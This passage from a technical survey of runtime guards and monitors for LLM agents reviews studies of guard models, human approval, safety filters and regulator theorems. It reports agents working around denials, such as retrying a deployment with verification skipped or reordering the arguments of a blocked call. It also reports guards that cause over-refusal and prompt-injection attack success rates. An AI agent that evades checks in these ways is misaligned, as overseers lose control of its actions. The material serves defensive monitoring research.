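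Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two cheaper, classifier-like models that return only probabilities. The language models repeated 96.0% of one model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. Sending uncertain cases from a cheap model to a language model cut costs but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some shared errors may come from faulty human labels, which would make correct judges appear wrong together.

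More promisingly, the study by Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open-weight judges, but the small judges were much less accurate. On one dataset, a mixed panel of 11 judges reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone.

A person is also a weak second monitor if they approve nearly everything. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and Anthropic's judge stopped 937. Of the 116 the judge allowed, the testers stopped only six, so 110 got past both. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

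### StepGuard

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to check tool calls before they run. The model, released in August 2026, reads the user's request, the available tools, the history and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then a verdict of safe or unsafe and the source of any risk.

Real violations are rare, so the team generated StepGuard's training data. A language model planned a task with exactly one unsafe action and simulated the run, including the tools' outputs. The system then kept everything before the unsafe action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless run used the same tools so that StepGuard wouldn't learn to treat a tool's name as evidence of danger. In the batch with reported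 figures, automatic checks discarded 69% of the generated groups of runs.

The final training set had 7,000 examples, half of them safe. After training on the first 3,000, StepGuard classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The team used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever class had the lower accuracy. This lowered accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe cases and raised it to 78.4% on safe ones, so the guard missed more violations but flagged fewer safe cases.

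StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of completed runs, the same as GPT-5.4. On two benchmarks of single actions, it averaged 84.8%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. It was weaker on openly harmful requests. On one of the single-action benchmarks it scored 73.8%, while three ordinary content filters scored between 80% and 82%. In a separate experiment, adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent raised its score by 8.3 points.

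The team also placed several guards in front of the same live agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests malicious requests from the user. The team built StepGuard from Qwen3-4B, and TS-Guard is an earlier guard for single actions.

| | No guard | Qwen3-4B | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 25.1% | 12.3% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
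| AgentDojo: legitimate tasks completed | 89.7% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 21.2% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn: legitimate tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm: malicious score | 22.8 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm: legitimate tasks completed | 70.9% | 67.3% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all attacks without reducing useful work, and its checks took about 7% of the task time. On AgentHarm, completion of legitimate tasks fell by 18 points. The attacks didn't adapt to the guard, so these results don't measure how well it would stop an attacker who studies it.

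In a smaller test on 100 runs that people had checked by hand, half of them unsafe, StepGuard caught 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of runs were unsafe, only about one in 28 flagged runs would be unsafe. Everyday use would probably produce fewer false alarms, because half of the safe runs in this test contained an attack that the agent had resisted.

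Zheng and colleagues also sorted all 575 of StepGuard's errors on the five benchmarks by their main cause.

| False alarms (307) | Share | Misses (268) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | Malicious intent | 19.8% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | Misunderstood tool or malicious use of one | 17.5% |
| Poor workmanship mistaken for danger | 20.8% | Breach of authorisation or privacy | 17.5% |
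| Authorised external or wide-ranging action | 4.9% | Harm that developed over several steps | 17.5% |
| Other | 4.9% | Prompt injection that depended on context | 16.4% |
| | | Harmful or false content | 6.7% |
| | | Other | 4.5% |

StepGuard's largest group of false alarms came from treating a sensitive tool as a sign of danger, even though its training data included harmless examples. These false alarms matter most for the refund agent, whose main tool pays out money. A shop that used StepGuard would need to measure its false alarms on ordinary refunds before letting it block any.

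## Responding to an alarm

When a hard limit rejects a call or a monitor raises an alarm, the harness can end the run, refuse only that call with or without an explanation, carry out a safe action instead, undo what has already happened, or ask a person.

| Response | Safe when | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Stopping leaves nothing half-finished | The whole task, including its harmless parts | A clean stopping point |
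| Refuse the call | Doing nothing is safe for now | The agent may repeat the call or get stuck | A check that runs before the call |
| Refuse and explain | Knowing the reason doesn't help the agent get around the check | Time for another attempt | A specific reason, and a model that acts on it |
| Substitute a safe action | The substitute is safe in every state where the harness may use it | The customer may get something they didn't ask for | A fallback that someone has tested in advance |
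| Undo | Nobody has yet relied on the result | Clean-up, plus any harm done before the reversal | A reversible action and a record of the earlier state |
| Ask a person | The action can wait and the reviewer has the facts | Delay and the reviewer's attention | Enough reviewers |

### One refund, six responses

Suppose the refund agent again proposes the 260-dollar headphone refund without a supervisor's approval. If the harness ends the run, the shop keeps its money but the customer has to start again. Stopping can also do harm if the agent has just cancelled a replacement pair to issue the refund, because the customer then has neither the replacement nor the refund.

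When a guardrail blocks a refund, refusing only that tool call lets the conversation continue. If the model receives a bare error, it may treat the error as a payment service failure and propose the same refund again. An error message with an explanation directs it to ask a supervisor instead.

As a substitute, the harness could open a supervisor request for 260 dollars and tell the customer that the claim is under review. Neither step moves money, so this is safe whatever the model intended. The harness must also record the substitution in the context, or the model may tell the customer that the refund went through. Engineers can write such a fallback by hand, or a program can learn one.

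Undoing a payment matters only if the alarm comes after it. The shop can cancel a gift card until the customer spends it, but it would have to ask the customer to return a refund made to a bank card. It could make refunds easier to reverse by holding each one for an hour before sending it to the payment service, but then every honest customer would have to wait. Software is easier to restore. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check by the model that screens its other actions, because developers can review those edits later through version control.

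If the harness refers the refund to a person, the refund waits until a supervisor has reviewed it. Supervisors can't review every call, so the shop needs a way to choose which ones they see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the refund agent, it might allow order lookups, block payments to anyone but the customer and send large refunds to a supervisor.

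### Returning the reason to the agent

Refusing a whole task is wasteful if only part of it is unsafe, as when a legitimate request leads the agent to a web page with planted instructions. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter guard model trained for such cases. Tri-Guard reads the request, the history and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis and chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse". If it chooses "update", the harness withholds the call and adds the analysis to the context, and the agent proposes something else. Tri-Guard checks at most three proposals per step.

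The main test combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacks, planted either in the user's request or in a tool result. The four agents tested ran on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. The table gives averages over the four agents and both kinds of attack.

| | No guard | Tri-Guard's base model, before training | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 74.4% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
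| Original tasks completed | 28.5% | 26.4% | 68.6% |
| Cases the agent refused | 5.3% | 56.9% | 20.4% |

Before training, the guard stopped more attacks, but mostly by making the agent give up. After training, it let through about twice as many attacks, but the agents completed more than twice as many tasks. Task completion had a lot of room to improve because the planted text told agents to use only the attacker's tool, so unguarded agents often abandoned the original task.

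Tri-Guard made the agents less useful on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, where there is no attack to recover from. Their refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 15.6% on average, and their score fell from 86.5 to 75.8 out of 100. Their score on harmful tasks, where lower is better, fell from 47.8 to 13.1. Tri-Guard also increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with Qwen3-32B as the agent.

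*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests feedback mainly on ordinary mistakes. Its benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, and in about a third of them the tools return faulty, confusing or hostile results. Three guards check whether a proposed tool call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is relevant. They pass the call, block it or return corrective feedback. After two failed retries, the harness blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

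Across six models, the guards raised the share of scenarios handled correctly by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points over no guard. They outperformed safety instructions in the prompt on every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guards corrected 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused failures in 2 of 429 successful ones. Naik and colleagues report no separate figure for harm, because a scenario counts as correct only if both the answer and the tool calls are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guards and judged the results, so the guards and the judge may make the same mistakes about which tools a task needs. The judge agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the team works for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the benchmark.

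The results were much weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) introduced 45 tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the agent could easily delete other browsing history too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action and explained its objections. The harness ended the run after two failed retries.

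The agent safely completed 28 tasks with the guard and 28 without it, while unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it. The main problem was probably detection. The agent gets an explanation only if the guard flags an action. On a separate test, the guard classified 79.9% of single actions correctly, but every guard tested did much worse on the actions taken from these tasks.

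### The explanation or the second attempt

A guard that returns feedback gives the agent both an explanation and another attempt, and the extra attempt alone may be enough to correct the error. If an agent that has gone wrong proposes an acceptable call on 40% of fresh attempts, two retries with no explanation would correct 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its failures.

None of the three studies separates these effects, because none tests a harness that refuses a call and allows a retry without giving the reason. Sun and colleagues come closest by comparing trained and untrained guards in the same loop, but training changed the guard's decisions as well as its messages. Their update message also lists the tools the agent has already used and suggests considering different ones, which might help even without the analysis.

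Sankar and colleagues included bare denials in the LeanGuard experiment and found that explanations helped agents recover from refusals but had no clear effect on overall task success. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also includes a suitable comparison, called Empty, which removes the explanation, policy information, suggested actions and risk score from the feedback. A team could run the same tasks with no retry, a retry after a bare refusal and a retry after a refusal with a reason. The difference in results between the last two would show how much the explanation helps.

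### What an explanation gives away

An agent that receives a message naming the failed check also learns what the check examines. This matters less the more closely the check matches the rule. The once-per-order test is nearly the same as its rule, so an agent that passes it has almost certainly obeyed the rule, and the shop can explain the test in full. But when a monitor estimates risk from wording or context, an agent can change the wording or context without making the action any safer.

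An agent can work around a denial without scheming. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. That is useful when the other path is safe. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped verification. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when a harness blocked a small model from repeating a failed call exactly, the model sometimes made nearly the same call with the arguments reordered.

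Retries also give a monitor more chances to miss a violation. The shop's monitor misses 10% of violations. If an agent proposes three versions of a forbidden action and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A hard limit doesn't have this problem, because the code returns the same result every time.

When an alarm is based on an estimated risk, the safest explanation gives the policy and a permitted next step, but not the score or the features that raised it. Limiting retries also helps. Claude Code returns each denial with its reason and an instruction not to work around it. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. At the classifier's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent making only harmless calls would make about 5,000 before reaching 20 denials,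 so a session that reaches 20 is worth reviewing.

### How reliable human approval is

A person who approves actions is also part of the control loop, with an error rate and a limited capacity. Anthropic's account of replacing permission prompts with a classifier reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were bad.

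Error rates are more informative. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task.

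Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

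Better prompts can reduce these errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved, so the reviewer can spot the violation only by connecting the report to the earlier copying. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. One group saw a conventional prompt, a second saw the user's instructions with a full log of events, and a third saw the same facts as the log, arranged around a one-statement summary of the action's consequence.

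| | Conventional prompt | Full log | Consequence summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information probably helped most. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for its effect on unsafe approvals runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The volunteers worked for only about 20 minutes, so the study doesn't measure how they would perform late in a working day.

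### How many alarms one reviewer can examine

A supervisor who spends six hours a day on alarms could handle about 650 at 33.2 seconds each, or about 1,325 at the conventional prompt's 16.3 seconds. Both figures are too high, because the times are medians, which don't reflect how long the slow cases take, and because nobody works without pauses. If the supervisor also has to open the order and check photographs of the goods, an alarm might take five minutes, which leaves time for 72. Fatigue also limits the number. If the shop allows 50 alarms in a sitting and four sittings a day, the supervisor can examine 200.

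The shop's monitor raises 288 alarms a day. Handling them would take two supervisors if each can handle 200 a day, or four if each can handle 72. Without the monitor, reviewing all 10,000 calls would take 15 or 16 people, even if each could review 650 a day.

Even when there are enough supervisors, they make mistakes. Of the 288 alarms, 90 are violations and 198 are harmless. With the error rates from the consequence summary, supervisors would approve about 22 of the violations and refuse about 28 of the harmless calls. If the harness refused all 288 automatically, it would stop those 22 violations but also refuse about 170 more harmless calls. Leaving aside the supervisors' pay, human review is therefore better only if a missed violation is less than about eight times as bad as a needless refusal. With the conventional prompt, the limit is about four times.

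This calculation may overrate the reviewers, since violations are less common among the shop's alarms than in the study, and people may pay less attention when most alarms are false. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

Systems can also ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. A supervisor could likewise approve a whole settlement for the broken headphones, provided the harness then holds the agent to the exact terms.

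Anthropic lets a classifier make most approval decisions. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

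The refund agent can divide its alarms in a similar way. The harness can block clear violations and give the reason, and send large refunds and disputed cases to supervisors. If no supervisor is free, the harness should hold the refund and tell the customer when to expect a decision.

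## Predicting a violation and steering away from it

A check on each proposed action can come too late, because permitted actions can lead to a state from which every continuation fails. Suppose the shop promises to settle each valid claim within 48 hours. A supervisor may need up to eight hours to approve a refund above 200 dollars, and a customer may need up to three hours to send a photograph. The customer with the broken 260-dollar headphones has a valid claim, and at hour 38 the refund agent asks for one more photograph. No rule forbids this, and the deadline is ten hours away. But the photograph may not arrive until hour 41 and the supervisor's approval until hour 49, and blocking the agent's later calls can't stop the deadline from passing.

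Exact rules can include some foresight. Agent-C, for example, rejects a call if no continuation could satisfy its formal rules. But it doesn't estimate how long a supervisor takes or what a customer will do next.

### Safe sets and safety filters

In control theory, the safe set contains every state from which some course of action permanently avoids failure. A state can be outside this set before any failure has occurred. If both delays are as long as possible, the agent can keep the headphone claim in the safe set by asking a supervisor no later than hour 40.

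A fallback policy is a rule for choosing actions that keep the system in the safe set. In this example, the fallback is to send the claim to a supervisor immediately. A safety filter allows the agent's proposed action if the next state would still be safe, and otherwise carries out the fallback. At hour 36, the filter allows the request for a photograph because the answer arrives by hour 39. At hour 38, it overrides the request and sends the claim to a supervisor.

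The guarantee holds because every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The filter allows only such actions, and the fallback always supplies one, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. The shop can write this filter by hand because it depends only on a clock and two known delays. For a moving car or a complicated website, nobody can list the safe states, so engineers have to compute or estimate them.

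### The best achievable worst margin

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a language model both to estimate the safe set and to supply the fallback. They argue that most guardrails for agents only detect danger and then refuse to act, which can itself cause harm. For example, a car may crash if its driving agent refuses to steer at high speed.

Their method starts from a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far the true state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. In driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the headphone claim, it could be the hours left before the deadline while the claim is open.

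The value function V(z) is the best achievable worst margin:

V(z) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(s)]

Here z is the guard's representation of the situation, which it builds from recent text. For each policy, the formula finds the run's smallest margin from failure, then picks the policy that makes this margin largest. For the headphone claim at hour t, with no request to a supervisor yet, V is 48 − (t + 8), or 40 − t, so it is 4 at hour 36 and −1 at hour 41. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more.

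Nobody can try every policy over every future, so the method uses a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

V(z) = max over actions a of Q(z, a), where Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(z′)}

The marks denote the state after the action. Suppose a car can go straight on or turn left. Going straight leaves it 5 metres from an obstacle but too close to turn away, so its best later margin is −2, a collision. Turning left leaves it 1 metre from the road's edge, a distance it can keep. Q is then min(5, −2) = −2 for going straight and min(1, 1) = 1 for turning. A guard that compared only the next margins would choose to go straight.

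When outcomes are random, the equation uses the average of V(z′), which can hide a danger. If an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth −2, from which failure is unavoidable, the average is 4. The filter would therefore allow the action as long as the immediate margin is positive.

### Training the guard

The guard, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 1 billion parameters. During training, it chooses actions in a simulator, which returns the resulting margin. Reinforcement learning then moves the guard's estimate of Q towards the value given by the Bellman equation. The guard uses this estimate both to monitor the agent and to choose a fallback. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is negative, the guard flags that action and replaces it with the one that has the highest estimate.

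Repeated updates with the plain equation need not settle on one answer, so Pandya and colleagues used a discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

They set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Discounting makes the training workable, but it can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, if the next margin is 10 and the best later value is −0.05, failure is unavoidable, but the formula gives 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 0.05, a positive score of about 0.05.

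For driving, the researchers added a second margin for reaching the goal, because a guard that only avoided obstacles might never reach it. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the setting. The trained guard can work with different agents because it needs only their proposed actions and the text describing the situation.

### Driving, shopping and driver advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, a model reads distances and angles as text and chooses to steer left, right or straight. The researchers first let each model steer alone.

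| Model steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference guard with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard learned much more from simulated outcomes than the third model did from another model's judgments. A model trained instead on the reference guard's choices reached the goal 81.9% of the time, so the quality of the training signal seems to explain most of the difference. The GPT-5 result doesn't show how well a model would steer if it reasoned at length before each choice.

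The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter for three small agents and compared it with a guard they trained in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. This second guard predicted whether the next action would cause a crash, and it could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation, but its agents reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a separately trained fallback made little difference, since the guard often raised the alarm too late to turn. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents. This is good evidence that a monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for its fallback to work.

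ReGuard's own monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would fail. It missed the rest because it overestimated how often the fallback could recover.

The shopping test used only eight starting carts, too few to support a firm conclusion. The guard had to bring each cart under a 50-dollar budget before checkout by removing at most five items. Removing a cheap item looks harmless but uses up one of the five removals. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

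In the third setting, ReGuard advises a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs without advice and 64.2% with it. A driver instructed to heed only urgent advice improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. But the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action at each step, which the driver didn't have when it drove alone, so ReGuard's task was to word the advice persuasively.

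A better comparison is with the untrained 1-billion-parameter model, which probably received the same hint. When each model gave advice at every step, the success rate was 82.4% with the untrained model and 84.9% with ReGuard. For the driver that needed urgent advice, the rates were 42.9% and 53.3%. Training therefore seems to have helped mainly when the wording mattered.

### What is lost when the value function is learned

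The two-step guarantee holds only if a positive score means that a safe continuation exists. A learned value function may give a positive score to a state that has none, as ReGuard's missed warnings show. The agent can then leave the safe set without an alarm, and by the time the score turns negative, the fallback may have no safe action left. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the learned guard. They suggest that statistical tests after training could bound its errors.

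The text the guard reads is another source of error, because one description can fit several real situations. If the text doesn't mention that the supervisor has gone home, for example, the guard can't tell whether it can still settle a claim. A cautious filter would require safety in every situation that fits the description, but the paper treats the guard's representation as pointing to a single state to keep the formulas simple.

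The method also needs a simulator that reports real consequences. Each trained guard fits one definition of failure, so if the shop shortened its deadline from 48 hours to 24, it would have to retrain the guard, whereas the handwritten filter would need only a new number. The shop should therefore write rules for any part of the safe set that it can state exactly and train a guard only for the rest.

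### ProbGuard: predicting risk from earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule if it keeps behaving as it has in earlier runs. A value function instead measures the best margin the agent can still achieve. At hour 39, the headphone claim has a positive value because the agent can still ask a supervisor, but the predicted risk is high if this agent usually asks for another photograph at that point. The value function identifies the last moment at which an override works. ProbGuard can warn earlier, but its prediction doesn't show that a safe action still exists.

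ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. In one household example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each valid combination of answers is one state.

ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will ever reach an unsafe one. ProbGuard raises an alert if this probability exceeds a set limit, for example if the robot has a 14% risk of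 a violation and the limit is 10%.

Suppose the refund agent is in a dispute about a refund that the policy doesn't allow. After each message, the conversation ends safely with probability 0.7, stays in the same state with probability 0.2, or leads to a promise the shop won't keep with probability 0.1. Let r be the eventual risk of such a promise. The agent can make the promise immediately, or it can stay in the same state and face the same risk again:

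r = 0.1 + 0.2·r

r = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

If the shop allows a risk of at most 0.1, the next message alone is within the limit, but the whole dispute isn't.

This estimate depends heavily on the number of recorded runs. Suppose the shop derived its probabilities from 30 visits to this state, of which 21 ended safely, six stayed and three led to a violation. The conversation therefore left the state 24 times, three of them to a violation. The 95% interval for the eventual risk runs from about 3% to 32%, so the shop can't tell whether the true risk is above its limit. ProbGuard's standard method adds one to the count of every valid transition, so that a transition missing from the sample doesn't get a probability of zero. Here that would raise the estimate from 0.125 to 4/26, or about 0.154.

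### How early and how accurate the warnings were

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. One version ended the run when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. Another added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

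| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Ending runs at the strictest threshold prevented most violations but cut completed tasks by about 82%. Warning the agent at the same threshold preserved much more of its work but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. The table doesn't include an agent that was simply reminded of the safety rule at every step, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prediction.

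A second test measured how early ProbGuard could warn of traffic violations and collisions. It used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model. The table shows the average warning time in seconds for seven scenarios.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
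| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False-alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so an alarm at that setting gives no information about whether a violation is coming. At the threshold with no false alarms, ProbGuard still warned before every violation, but in three of the seven scenarios it did so less than a second ahead. One warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, while each check took about 0.1 seconds. In the other four scenarios, ProbGuard gave between 6 and 16 seconds' warning.

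Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. They calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that their experiments test whether the warnings are useful in practice but don't certify the chains.

Learning from more runs wouldn't fix a chain that leaves out something important. For example, two refund conversations may have the same yes-or-no facts, but in one the customer has already persuaded the agent that a supervisor approved the refund. The chain predicts the same risk for both, even though the model's next message depends on the whole context. Predictions made after a warning may also be wrong if the chain learned only from agents that received no warnings, because a warning changes the agent's behaviour.

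### What the good regulator theorem proves

ReGuard needs a simulator for training, and ProbGuard needs a learned Markov chain. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) argued that regulation always requires some such model. They also gave a reason to predict errors instead of waiting for them. Feedback can act only after an error occurs, but regulation that responds to the cause can, in principle, prevent the error completely. For example, a cow can restore its temperature after its blood has cooled, but it usually responds earlier, when its skin senses cold air.

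Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. They call regulation optimal when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

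The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible. All the responses it uses in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the others.

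The regulator in the earlier requisite-variety table gives one fixed response to each disturbance, so it is a model of the disturbances in Conant and Ashby's sense.

The title claims more than this. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that a "model" here only means that the regulator's output is a deterministic function of the system's state. A harness that refuses every refund meets this definition because it has one fixed response to every customer. Its outcome is always "no payment", so the entropy is zero, yet it contains no information about customers.

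Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good, since a harness that paid every refund request would be just as predictable. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's actual state, which a guard rarely knows. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses John Wentworth's version of the theorem for regulators with imperfect knowledge.

### The internal model principle and later theorems

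The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is stricter but applies to a narrower class of systems. Under this principle, a controller can completely remove the error caused by a given kind of disturbance, and keep doing so when the system's properties vary slightly, only if it contains a copy of whatever generates the disturbance.

The stored input in the first section's worked example is an integrator, which can reproduce a constant disturbance because it can hold any constant value. To reproduce a disturbance that rises and falls as a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator instead. It doesn't need a complete model of the system it regulates.

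Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that this result is fully general only for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. Nonlinear versions need further assumptions. An LLM agent isn't a linear system, so the principle doesn't establish what its harness must contain.

Ruffini's own theorem drops the assumption of linearity and treats the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs. It measures regulation by how much simpler the world's output becomes. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the output, compared with no regulation. Let M be the number of bits that knowing R saves in describing W. Given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair satisfies

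P(W, R) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. If the regulator saves 30 bits but a proposed pair shares only 20, the bound is C/1,024. Large savings therefore count against explanations in which the regulator and the world have little in common.

This bound makes some explanations unlikely but doesn't prove that a particular regulator contains a model. Its probabilities come from a rule that gives shorter programs more weight, and no algorithm can calculate the shortest description exactly. Ruffini suggests ordinary data compression as a practical approximation. The measure also shares a weakness with entropy, since a harness that refuses every refund would produce a very compressible record.

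Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, define success more as a safety filter does. They start with a set of good states and look for a "regulating set", a non-empty part of it that the system never leaves once inside. This set is specific to a given regulator, whereas a safe set contains the states from which some policy could succeed.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any regulator that succeeds in this sense as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator, and they may be trivial. This explains how simple robots can perform a task without any apparent model of their surroundings.

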